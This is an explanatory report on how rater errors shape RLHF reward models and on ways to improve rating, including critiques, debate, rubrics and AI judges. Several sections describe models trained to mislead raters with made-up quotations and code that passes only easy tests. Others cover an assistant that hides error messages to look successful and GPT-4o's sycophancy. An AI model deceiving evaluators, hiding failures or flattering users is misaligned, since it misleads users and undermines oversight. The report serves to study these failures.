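Lack of time also contributes to experts' errors. The reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam didn't have to verify the full reasoning behind an answer if that would take more than five minutes. A specialist may need longer than that just to find the relevant paper, and a question at the edge of one subfield can be unfamiliar to a specialist in a neighbouring one.

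### More work than specialists can check

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*). At a week per manuscript, one mathematician would need almost 14 years of full-time work to check them all. Mathematicians could divide the work, but only a few may know enough about a given topic to find a subtle gap in a proof.

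Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. If a proof passes this check, the formal statement follows from its definitions and assumptions, regardless of how long the proof is or how well it is explained, so nobody has to read each step to look for mistakes.

A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims. A small mistake in a definition can turn a hard theorem into an easy one, and Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. Someone also has to judge whether the result is new or interesting. But reading a statement and its definitions usually takes much less time than checking a long proof, so specialists can focus on the questions that need their judgment.

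OpenAI warns that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, and a specialist still needs to read the whole argument for each of them. Medical and legal advice can't be checked by formal proof. For example, nobody can prove from axioms that ibuprofen is safe for a particular patient.

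## What happens to a model trained on judgments that miss nuance?

Developers who train a model to give medical advice have to rely on people's judgments, including mistaken ones. Some mistakes do little harm, but others teach the model to prefer the wrong answer, and collecting more ratings doesn't fix this. The formula behind most reward models explains why.

### Random and systematic errors in the same formula

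Reward models usually learn from comparisons through the Bradley–Terry model, which public leaderboards also use to rank chatbots. Here it applies to two responses, A and B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

The reward model gives A the score rA and B the score rB. A lead of 1 predicts that raters will choose A 73% of the time, and a lead of 2 predicts 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions match the raters' choices as closely as possible. With enough votes on one pair, the gap between the scores settles at:

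rA − rB = ln(share who chose A / share who chose B)

So the reward model learns how often raters choose a response, but not why.

Suppose 90% of raters would choose A if they were paying attention, but a random 30% of votes come out reversed because people misclick or lose concentration. A then wins this share of the votes:

0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66

The gap in scores shrinks from 2.2 to about 0.7, but A still scores higher. Random reversals can't change which response wins unless they affect at least half the votes, and a developer can make up for the weaker signal by collecting more votes.

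Now suppose A is correct and B is wrong but more appealing, like the reassuring answer about ibuprofen. Raters who notice the error choose A. The rest go by appeal, and 70% of them choose B. If q is the share who notice, A wins this share of the votes:

q + (1 − q) × 0.3 = 0.3 + 0.7q

| Raters who notice the error | Votes for the correct answer | Score gap in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | −0.85 |
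| 10% | 37% | −0.53 |
| 29% | 50% | 0 |
| 50% | 65% | +0.62 |
| 80% | 86% | +1.82 |

If fewer than about 29% of raters notice the error, the wrong answer gets the higher reward. More data makes that result more certain, as Condorcet's theorem implies. When 10% notice, there is about a 0.3% chance that most of 101 votes go to the correct answer.

The share of raters who must notice the error depends on how appealing the wrong answer, B, is. If 55% of the raters who miss the error choose B, at least 9% of all raters have to notice it. If 90% of those who miss it choose B, at least 44% of all raters have to notice it.

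Developers typically collect only one or a few votes on each of many thousands of pairs of responses, and the reward model learns patterns across them. If raters usually miss the problem in reassuring medical answers, the reward model can learn to score reassuring answers higher, even on questions that no rater saw.

### How training enlarges a small preference

A model can end up giving the wrong answer far more often than raters chose it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. They started from a standard result about RLHF, in which developers reward high scores but penalise the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. The ideal outcome of that trade-off is:

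new probability of a response ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

β is how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose the model can give only two answers about ibuprofen, and gives the wrong one 20% of the time before training. If 10% of raters notice the error, the wrong answer scores 0.53 higher than the right one. With β = 1, training raises the wrong answer's share from 20% to 30%. With β = 5, the share rises to 78%, although only 63% of raters chose it.

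Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by generating several responses and keeping the one with the highest score. In the same example, a system that generates 16 responses would return the wrong answer 97% of the time, because the wrong answer scores higher and nearly always appears at least once among the 16.

Under weak optimisation, a bad habit becomes more common if responses that show it score higher on average than responses that don't. Under stronger optimisation, a few wrong answers with exceptionally high scores can be enough to reinforce the habit, even if wrong answers score lower on average. But this kind of training amplifies what the model already does, so it has little effect on agreement with users' false beliefs if the model has high confidence in the facts and almost never agrees with such beliefs to begin with.

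These results are about an idealised training process, which real methods only approximate. In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement with a false belief, and that behaviour drifted in every set-up they tried.

### An experiment on persuasive wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training could make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. It used two tasks with checkable answers.

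In the reading task, the model answered a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. The questions came from QuALITY, a dataset in which three to five people had settled each answer without a time limit. In the programming task, the model wrote Python programs for problems from the APPS benchmark. A program counted as correct if it passed all the benchmark's tests for that problem, 34 on average. The models were small, with seven billion parameters each.

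The researchers trained the reading model separately with two reward models, one that had learned from people's verdicts on arguments for particular answers and another that had learned from the public's votes on Chatbot Arena. For programming, they didn't have enough human verdicts to train a reward model, so they simulated a rater. In a pilot study, people had checked each program with 2.4 simple tests on average, so the simulated rater approved any program that passed the two easiest tests. Its verdicts correlated at 0.59 with those of real raters, close to the 0.63 between two real raters.

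People then judged the models' answers to 250 questions from each dataset, without knowing whether an answer came from before or after the training. For reading, the researchers hired 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For programming, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

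| | Reading, trained on verdicts about arguments | Reading, trained on Chatbot Arena votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that raters approved | up 6.0 points | up 9.4 points | up 14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely improved. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that raters accepted as correct, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. In the first column, raters ended up wrong more often than if they had guessed at random.

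Raters used their full three minutes on the reading task both times and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds compared with 540), so they hadn't become lazier. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the set-up, so the result wasn't due to a few gullible people.

### What the persuasive wrong answers looked like

Before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which raters easily noticed. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and their reasoning errors were subtler. It also picked misleading fragments from the passage or invented more convincing evidence. On a question about redirecting money to open-access journals, the trained model defended the wrong answer with made-up quotations full of precise economic figures, and a rater agreed because the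 "statement and statistics" supported it.

The model's incorrect programs changed in a similar way. Those written before training typically failed the first test a rater tried, while some written afterwards passed all three to five of the rater's tests. In one example, raters recognised that the earlier program was wrong but approved the trained model's program, even though it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier one.

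The later programs were also harder to read, with more nested loops and fewer separate functions. Raters who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on simple tests, which these programs tended to pass. The programs also contained fewer of the mistakes raters look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

### How far to trust the result

Raters had three minutes for a passage that takes about 15 minutes to read. They were already wrong about 42% of the time before the training, so many of them were probably guessing, which would have made them easier to sway. More time might have reduced the effect. However, the limit isn't absurd, since Google's raters for Bard sometimes had only three minutes too.

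Training may also have rewarded persuasion more in small models. When a problem is too hard for a model, it can raise its score more easily by making a wrong answer convincing than by finding the correct one. A stronger model would solve more of the problems, but it could also argue more convincingly for its wrong answers.

The programming result partly follows from the simulated reward. Training rewarded the model for passing two easy tests, and it learned to write programs that pass easy tests. This shows the effect of training against a weak check, but real raters might also have rewarded readable code. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, so the flawed reward caused the problem.

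In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raised a more serious objection after inspecting the code. During training, the software had cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were never given the passage. So the model being trained usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognised it. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code themselves, the trained model picked the same letter about 98% of the time.

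A follow-up repeated the Chatbot Arena version of the reading experiment with the full passages and a newer model, Llama 3.1, which was allowed to reason before answering. The model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment accuracy had stayed at around 50%. When the passages were cut again but the other changes were kept, accuracy hardly rose above chance, but it no longer fell as the reward increased.

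Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information by design, because real raters can't check long sources either. That is a reasonable defence of limiting the reward model's information, although the paper never mentions it. It's less convincing as a defence of cutting the model's own input, since few developers would deliberately train a model on questions about text it wasn't given.

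Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three set-ups and didn't have people judge the answers. A model that is right 72% of the time could still make its wrong answers more persuasive, and nobody has tested whether theirs did. They didn't rerun the programming experiment, but they found that its software had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code.

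The original study therefore shows that people can become worse at judging a model as it trains on a poor reward, but it's weak evidence about how often normal RLHF has this effect. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers some separate support. It reports that after RLHF more than 80% of a model's responses got the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. In a marketplace-based test, the model also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, vague wording and true but misleading statements.

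### Raters who see only part of what matters

The critics don't dispute that training on human feedback can reward a model for misleading people. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) proved in *When Your AIs Deceive You* under what conditions this happens when raters judge sensibly but see only part of what the model did.

In one example, an assistant is asked to install software, and the rater sees only a log of the results. The assistant can suppress error messages, so an empty log may mean either that it didn't try or that it failed and hid the error.

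Suppose, using invented values, that the installation works half the time. A success is worth 6 to the user, a failure that appears in the log is worth −3, and a hidden failure is worth −4 because the user finds out later. Not trying is worth 0. A rater who sees an empty log thinks there is a 25% chance that the assistant hid a failure, and so values the empty log at −1.

| What the assistant does | Average value to the user | Average value as the rater sees it |
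|---|---|---|
| Tries, and logs any error | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Tries, and hides any error | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −1.0 |

Training on this rater's choices teaches the assistant to hide errors, even though honest logging is better for the user. The rater would prefer honest logging only if they thought the chance of a hidden failure was above 75%. More comparisons wouldn't help, because the result holds even with an unlimited number.

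Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, where the model makes its work look better than it is. Raters who are too suspicious cause the opposite problem, overjustification, where the model wastes effort on proving that it did well. It is like a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next step. If the behaviour the rater rates highest isn't optimal for the user, and what happened fully determines what the rater sees, then a model that learns that behaviour must show at least one of these faults compared with a model that does what is best for the user.

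The ibuprofen example is similar to the empty log, even though the rater reads every word of the response. A missing kidney warning could mean that there is no risk or that the response left the risk out. A lay rater who assumes there is no risk will reward the omission. Lang and colleagues note that people may also miss a falsehood because they don't fully understand what they see.

If a developer knew exactly what raters believed about the things they couldn't see, training could sometimes correct for those beliefs. This worked in three of four small simulations where ordinary RLHF had failed. But nobody knows a real rater's beliefs that exactly, and in some cases raters' choices don't contain enough information to recover what they want.

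### Confident scores for divided votes

If some raters notice a nuance and others don't, the developer could at least treat their split vote as a warning. That information is mostly lost in standard reward models, because developers usually train them on the majority's choice, so a three-to-one vote counts the same as four to nil.

In their study of why raters disagree, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on the two datasets and tested each on 500 new pairs of responses. One model, trained on HelpSteer2, predicted helpfulness scores from 1 to 5. The average gap between its scores for the two responses was 1.57 when no rater had rejected the majority's choice, still 1.34 when raters had strong preferences in opposite directions, and 0.86 even when most raters had called the pair a tie.

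A Bradley–Terry model trained on MultiPref had similar trouble with ties. It gave its favoured response a 79% chance of winning when raters agreed, and a 66% chance when most of them called a tie. Training on every individual vote instead of the majority's choice lowered these figures to 67% and 58%, but Zhang and colleagues found that the model still treated divided votes much like agreed ones.

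Many of these splits come from differences in taste, and a decisive score then teaches the model to please only one group of users. If lay raters outvote a pharmacist, a decisive score turns their mistake into a firm preference. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models that predict a range of scores for each response were better at telling divided votes from those where raters agreed.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

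OpenAI has described a case in which user feedback probably helped make a product worse. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

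The update added a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI considers this signal often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and the company believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

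Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy that it could have used to investigate their unease. The company chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

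By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. It has since said that it will block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even if the only evidence is people's impressions.

The testers seem to have noticed a real nuance before it showed up in the statistics, though "slightly off" is vague, and OpenAI doesn't say how often such impressions turn out to be false alarms. The case is also better evidence about users than about paid raters, because users who enjoy praise have a reason to reward it, and paid raters are usually judging praise addressed to somebody else. The update changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, so OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment and not a controlled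 test.

### Why imperfect ratings often work

Training on imperfect ratings has nevertheless made models much more useful. OpenAI's raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Their preference could partly reflect the raters' quirks, but the InstructGPT models also did better on tests of truthfulness. In the corrected reading experiment, accuracy also rose by 23 points with a reward model trained on people's general preferences.

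The ratings behind such successes can be very noisy. According to *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons. Wu randomly reversed some of that dataset's labels and trained reward models on the result. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses halved when 16% of the labels were reversed for a small model, and 33% for a larger one. With 30% reversed, the small model still picked the raters' preferred response more than 61% of the time.

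This resilience can also hide damage. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, which a developer would probably overlook. As the labels got worse, the reward model's scores also depended more on length. With half the labels reversed, they contained no information about which response was better, and choosing the highest-scoring of 64 responses was no better than choosing at random. But the reward model's scores kept rising as the number of responses increased, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen what looked like steady progress.

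Which labels were wrong also mattered. Wu ran two other tests, each reversing 30% of the labels. Reversing the labels on pairs with the largest score gaps left most of the signal intact, while reversing those on pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed it. Raters who miss subtle differences probably make more of their mistakes on close pairs, so an overall error rate can make their ratings look safer than they are. The second test is a worst case, though, because real raters wouldn't get every close pair wrong.

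### What decides the outcome

Whether training improves the model depends mainly on whether enough raters notice an error to outweigh its appeal to the rest. Kabir's programmers recognised 61% of ChatGPT's wrong answers. If 70% of those who missed an error preferred the wrong answer, as in the earlier example, the correct answer would win about 73% of the votes, and training would improve the model. Shekar's lay readers rejected only 13% of the inaccurate medical answers. On the same assumption, the correct answer would win 39% of the votes, and training would make the model worse. This comparison is rough, since both studies had people judge answers one at a time, and the 70% is invented.

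By the same arithmetic, if pharmacists always caught the ibuprofen error and lay raters never did, pharmacists would have to cast at least 29% of the votes on such questions to change the result. A few pharmacists spread among hundreds of lay raters wouldn't be enough, but sending drug questions to the pharmacists could be.

The outcome also depends on whether the model can score well by being right. In the reading experiment, a model that could see the whole passage became more accurate, while a model that saw only a fragment could do little to raise its score except sound convincing. Current models can answer many questions that were too hard for those of 2024, which should make it easier to improve accuracy on ordinary tasks. The risk that a model learns to sound convincing instead is greater on problems near the limit of its ability, which are often the hardest for raters to check.

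A slight bias in the reward may be tolerable if the model stays close to its original behaviour, but stronger training can make the same bias dominate. Developers can limit the damage by including rewards that don't depend on what raters notice, such as whether a program passes a thorough set of tests. These rewards need enough weight, or a popular but biased signal can override them.

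## What helps raters notice more, and can AI judges fill the gap?

The share of raters who notice an error largely determines whether their judgments improve a model or make it worse. Developers can try to raise that share by changing the rating task or by having another model point out possible faults. They can also use AI judges for some of the rating. These cost much less than people but also miss some kinds of error.

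### More time and clearer instructions

Extra time should help raters who know how to look for an error but are too rushed. It helps less when raters wouldn't recognise the error if they saw it. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's contractors review programs containing deliberately inserted bugs. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python, and they could run the code and consult manuals. They typically spent about 50 minutes on a review, whereas Kabir's programmers had about two minutes per answer. The contractors still caught substantially fewer of the bugs than language models did.

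McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because the contractors made fewer comments than the models. Some contractors also lacked knowledge the task required, such as familiarity with a particular Python library, and some bugs were hard to find. The study didn't vary how long people had, so 50 minutes may well have been better than five. But experienced people with plenty of time can evidently still miss a lot.

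Clearer instructions helped in one small experiment. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) used written definitions to classify texts from published political science studies. On one task, about an adversary's domestic politics, agreement among the three of them was only about 0.27 (alpha). They then rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions, explicit rules about what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. When they classified the same texts again, alpha rose to about 0.64.

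The three had written the new rules and had already seen the texts, so they may have come to share an understanding that the instructions don't fully capture. But most of the recent language models in the study also matched the human labels more closely under the new rules, which suggests that the wording itself helped. Two small models did worse, perhaps because the longer instructions were harder for them to apply.

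Rewriting instructions is much cheaper than hiring more raters, since one or two people can do it after reading the cases a pilot group disagreed on. It works only if the raters could have judged correctly with a better definition. A clearer definition of "safe", for example, wouldn't make up for a lay rater not knowing what ibuprofen does to the kidneys.

### Marking the fault and splitting up the score

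A single overall score lets a rater rely on a general impression. Asking the rater to mark each faulty passage forces them to read closely and leaves a record that others can check.

The best-known test of this comes from machine translation. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues had professional translators mark each error in a translation and record its type and severity, with the whole document in view. The translators ranked the translation systems very differently from crowdworkers who had already scored them, and clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. Some automatic measures matched the translators' judgments better than the crowdworkers did. The study changed both the raters and the task, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from expertise and how much from marking errors. Paying professionals to mark every error is also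 far more expensive than collecting quick scores.

Rubrics take a different approach, in which somebody decides beforehand what a good response must contain. For the ibuprofen question, a pharmacist could write two items:

- Does the response ask which blood pressure tablets the user takes, or distinguish between them?
- Does it warn that ibuprofen can harm the kidneys when combined with some of these tablets?

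A lay rater can answer both questions without knowing any pharmacology, because the pharmacist has already supplied that knowledge. thenote.app's *A scalable framework for evaluating health language models*, a short summary of research on answers about metabolic health, reports that detailed yes/no rubrics produced significantly higher agreement than ordinary rating scales and took less than half the time. The summary doesn't show whether the judgments were more often correct.

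The time saved in rating also has to offset the time spent writing the rubric. A general rubric can cover thousands of responses, but the two ibuprofen items are useless for a question about antidepressants. OpenAI needed 262 physicians to write the rubrics for HealthBench.

A rubric also directs raters away from anything its author didn't think of. Neither ibuprofen item would catch a response that gave the kidney warning correctly but recommended a dangerous dose. This may be one reason the attorneys in JudgmentBench ranked legal answers much more accurately by comparing them freely than by scoring them against a rubric. A developer could combine a rubric for the known essentials with an open question about anything else that seems wrong.

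### Critiques written by another model

The hard part of judging the reassuring ibuprofen response is noticing that something is missing. If a second model comments that ibuprofen can injure the kidneys of people on certain tablets, the rater has a specific claim to look up. A critique can therefore help raters by pointing out a possible error, so that they only have to confirm it.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) found that critiques written by OpenAI's models helped people find flaws in summaries they would otherwise have missed. Some flaws were natural mistakes, and others were in summaries that people had written to mislead. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but the measurements suggested that even large models may have relevant knowledge that their critiques leave out. A rater therefore shouldn't assume that a response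 is sound because the model found nothing wrong.

Two years later, McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to criticise programs. Most of its training data came from what they called tampering. A contractor inserted a subtle bug into a program written by ChatGPT, described the bug, and checked that an existing critic missed it at least once in three attempts. The contractor then ranked several critiques of the altered program, and the researchers used RLHF to train CriticGPT to write critiques that would rank highly.

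Tampering makes the critiques easier to judge because a contractor who planted the bug can see at once whether a critique mentions it. Raters who saw a description of the bug also agreed more about which critiques were better.

On programs with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the models' critiques to the contractors' in 63% of cases. But the models had a serious weakness: they reported imaginary bugs and trivial faults much more often than people did. When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, the results were about as thorough as the model's own and contained fewer imaginary bugs, though still more than critiques by people working alone. Contractors often deleted the model's comments but less often added their own.

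A longer critique is more likely to mention a real bug but also more likely to include an imaginary one. The researchers could adjust how many comments CriticGPT produced, but they didn't know which balance would give the best training data. Finding out would have meant collecting separate ratings and training a separate model for each setting, which was too expensive.

They also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which wasn't code. Where the critic reported a problem, a second rater read the response with the critique, and in 24% of these cases concluded that the problem substantially lowered the response's rating. Without critiques, second raters rated only 6% of "flawless" responses that poorly.

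The gap suggests that the first raters missed a good deal, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The 24% covers only responses the critic objected to, which were probably worse than average. The second raters had also read an argument against the response, which may have convinced some of them of a fault that wasn't there.

In the earlier voting example, critiques that raised the share of raters who notice an error from 10% to 50% would raise the correct answer's share of the votes from 37% to 65%. Persuasive criticism of the correct answer could undo this gain, and would do so systematically if the critic repeated the same mistake across many similar answers. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and they didn't test whether training on assisted ratings produces a better model.

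### Debate before a human judge

In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers, so a rater sees both sides instead of the one side a single critique gives. Each model has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes. Debate should help if false claims are easier to attack than to defend, because a judge who couldn't have found an error alone could still recognise the better argument.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Khan, Hughes and colleagues, tested debate between models on questions about short stories from QuALITY. The models had access to the story but the judges didn't, to imitate a situation where the judge has less information than the models. Human judges chose the right one of two answers 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help.

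The researchers also tested consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer whether or not it is right. With AI judges, selecting more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, but selecting more persuasive consultants made them less accurate, because selection helped consultants arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for right ones. The experiment by Wen and colleagues on persuasive wrong answers resembles consultancy, since its raters also read one model's case for one answer, without an opponent who might have pointed out the invented quotations.

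The debate result may not apply to ordinary rating. Debaters could quote the story, and software showed judges which quotations were genuine, so judges had some reliable evidence without having read it. In a debate about drug interactions, both sides might cite real papers that a lay judge can't evaluate. Each question about the story also had one correct answer, while raters often choose between two responses that are each partly right. A developer would also have to pay people to read both sides' arguments on every item, which is hard to justify when a search could settle the question.

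### Suggestions that anchor raters

People tend to stay close to the first plausible answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how strongly this affects raters who review a model's suggestions. Their main experiment used 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about health and Covid vaccines. Five crowdworkers labelled each excerpt with whichever of 20 themes it contained, such as mistrust of vaccines or help from employers.

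One group worked without help. Three others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, either as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or as options already highlighted. The whole study had 410 participants.

| | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with GPT-4's labels when three of five raters had to agree | 40% | 81–87% |
| Overlap when four had to agree | 24% | 56–65% |
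| Overlap when all five had to agree | 8% | 28–38% |
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

The suggestions made people more confident that they had understood the task and answered well, but didn't speed them up. The extra time may have come from an added question about how useful the suggestions were. People who saw suggestions did no worse on simple comprehension checks, so they hadn't stopped reading.

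There was no independent list of correct themes, so GPT-4 may have improved some labels by drawing people's attention to themes they had overlooked. But the labels changed enough to alter a researcher's conclusions. Without suggestions, a decision based on data was one of the rarest themes, counted in only four excerpts, but with text suggestions it was counted in 19.

The suggestions also made GPT-4 look much more accurate. Its average F1 score was 0.47 against labels from the unassisted raters and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, though GPT-4's own labels were the same in both comparisons. A developer who has people approve a model's judgments and then tests the model against the approved judgments is partly comparing the model with itself. Agreement among the raters also becomes less informative, since it may reflect only the suggestion they all saw.

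Wrong suggestions matter most. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (2023), Si and colleagues had 80 crowdworkers check factual claims using either ChatGPT's explanations or search results. The two groups were about equally accurate, and the group with explanations was faster. But people relied too much on wrong explanations. Showing them one explanation of why a claim might be true and another of why it might be false reduced this overreliance, though they still did no better than with search results.

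Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) suggests a way for AI to help raters with less anchoring. It tested different kinds of AI help for people checking facts in model responses. Showing the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence led people to rely on it too much, while showing only the evidence it had found led to more appropriate trust. Combining human and AI ratings according to the AI's confidence also worked better than using either alone.

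For the ibuprofen question, a developer could therefore show raters the relevant page of a drug reference without telling them which response the model ranks higher. Raters could also record a first judgment before they see any critique. The developer would then know which raters changed their minds, and could have a pharmacist check whether the changes were correct.

### How closely AI judges match people

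Critiques and debates still need a person to read them. Many developers avoid that cost by having an AI judge score the responses itself.

The broadest early comparison, *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* by Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), introduced JUDGE-BENCH, 20 datasets containing more than 70,000 items that people had already judged. Eleven models judged the same items, usually with the instructions the people had received. GPT-4o matched the human judgments best overall, with an average kappa of 0.28 on tasks with categories and an average correlation of 0.50 on tasks with graded scores.

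Those averages hide large differences. When judging which of two responses followed an instruction better, GPT-4o matched the human labels with a kappa of 0.84 on ordinary examples, but 0.58 on examples in which the worse response had been made superficially attractive. Gemini 1.5's kappa fell from 0.79 to 0.29. The same kind of surface appeal that misleads people can therefore mislead AI judges.

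Kappas for medical safety were close to zero, partly because models often explained the medical issue instead of giving a verdict and the researchers replaced each missing verdict with a random one.

On graded tasks, every model's scores were closer to lay raters' scores than to experts'. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that lay raters and models may both rely on surface features while experts apply stricter standards, though they call this speculative. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures are out of date.

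Nakamura and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on one classification task from each of 14 political science studies. Three researchers, all PhD students, and 13 models each labelled 100 texts per task. On the seven tasks where the researchers agreed with one another most, their average agreement (alpha) was 0.61, and all but the oldest model had an alpha of 0.47 to 0.64 with them. On the other seven, the researchers' alpha was 0.28, and the same models had an alpha of 0.29 to 0.44 with them. The 165 crowdworkers, who each labelled a smaller selection, agreed with the researchers consistently less than the recent models did.

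The researchers conclude that quality alone gives little reason to prefer careful human labelling. That may be right for these tasks, but their human standard was modest. They had no training or practice on the tasks and didn't discuss difficult cases, and they acknowledge that a trained team would probably agree more. Sorting political texts by topic also differs from finding a dangerous omission in a fluent answer.

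AI judges do well when they have the evidence and well-established criteria. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* used a validated rubric to score AI-written summaries of clinical notes. OpenAI's o3-mini reached an intraclass correlation of 0.82 with human evaluators and took 22 seconds per evaluation.

### Clinicians and AI judges in Rwanda

Judging advice for a particular place requires knowledge that may not be in the text. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) compared AI judges with local clinicians on answers to questions from Rwandan community health workers. The health workers wrote the questions to resemble requests they might make for help with a patient, and five language models and local clinicians answered them.

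Six Rwandan general practitioners, with three to five years of experience, rated about 3,000 answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria. Two of them scored each answer independently, then a third clinician led them in discussing any scores that differed by more than one point. Five AI judges scored the same answers using the same criteria and four examples of human scoring.

The researchers called a judge equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its average score was within 0.2 points of theirs. The last column of the table shows how much the odds of a higher score increased when an answer was one standard deviation longer. For the clinicians this figure was 1.20.

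| AI judge | Criteria on which it matched clinicians | Overall tendency | Effect of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4 of 11 | Close to clinicians | 2.57 |
| MedGemma | 3 | Lenient | 1.11 |
| GPT-5 | 2 | Harsh | 1.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | Very lenient | 3.38 |
| GPT-OSS | 0 | Lenient | 1.98 |

Three of the five AI judges favoured long answers much more than the clinicians did, even though the judges were told to ignore length. But by the study's estimate, the clinicians favoured answers written by other clinicians more strongly than any AI judge favoured answers from its own model family.

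No AI judge matched the clinicians on demographic bias, such as bias related to age, gender, ethnicity or income. The judges gave nearly every answer a perfect score, while the clinicians thought some answers were biased. People with local knowledge may be able to see a nuance here that the models miss. But the study had no independent way to confirm that the clinicians were right, and the judges didn't fail in the same way on a related criterion, whether an answer took account of local conditions.

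Even four matches out of 11 may overstate the agreement, because the test compares averages. An AI judge could give the same average score as the clinicians while marking down entirely different answers. On individual answers, agreement between an AI judge and a clinician was low, with an average kappa of 0.22, compared with 0.32 between two clinicians and 0.53 between two AI judges.

Combining several AI judges into a jury can cancel out opposite tendencies, such as Gemini's leniency and GPT-5's harshness. The best jury matched the clinicians on five criteria, one more than Claude alone. It couldn't correct the scores for demographic bias, because all its members erred in the same direction. Subasic and colleagues found a larger gain on everyday conversation, where combining judges raised the correlation with human ratings by about 30% over single AI judges.

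Most of the judges also did worse in Kinyarwanda than in English. MedGemma became more lenient and GPT-5 harsher, though GPT-OSS moved closer to the clinicians.

These results are much less favourable to AI judges than OpenAI's, which showed GPT-4.1 matching physicians on all 34 of the HealthBench criteria tested. Williams and colleagues point out that HealthBench uses specific yes/no criteria, while theirs were broad and had five levels. A judge that can't reliably rate "omission of important information" might still be able to check whether an answer mentions a particular dose. The AI judges in the Rwandan study also had simple prompts, and local guidelines or better examples might have improved their scores.

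### Testing an AI judge against people who miss the same things

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a way to decide whether an AI judge is good enough to replace human raters. The test needs at least three human raters and only 50 to 100 items.

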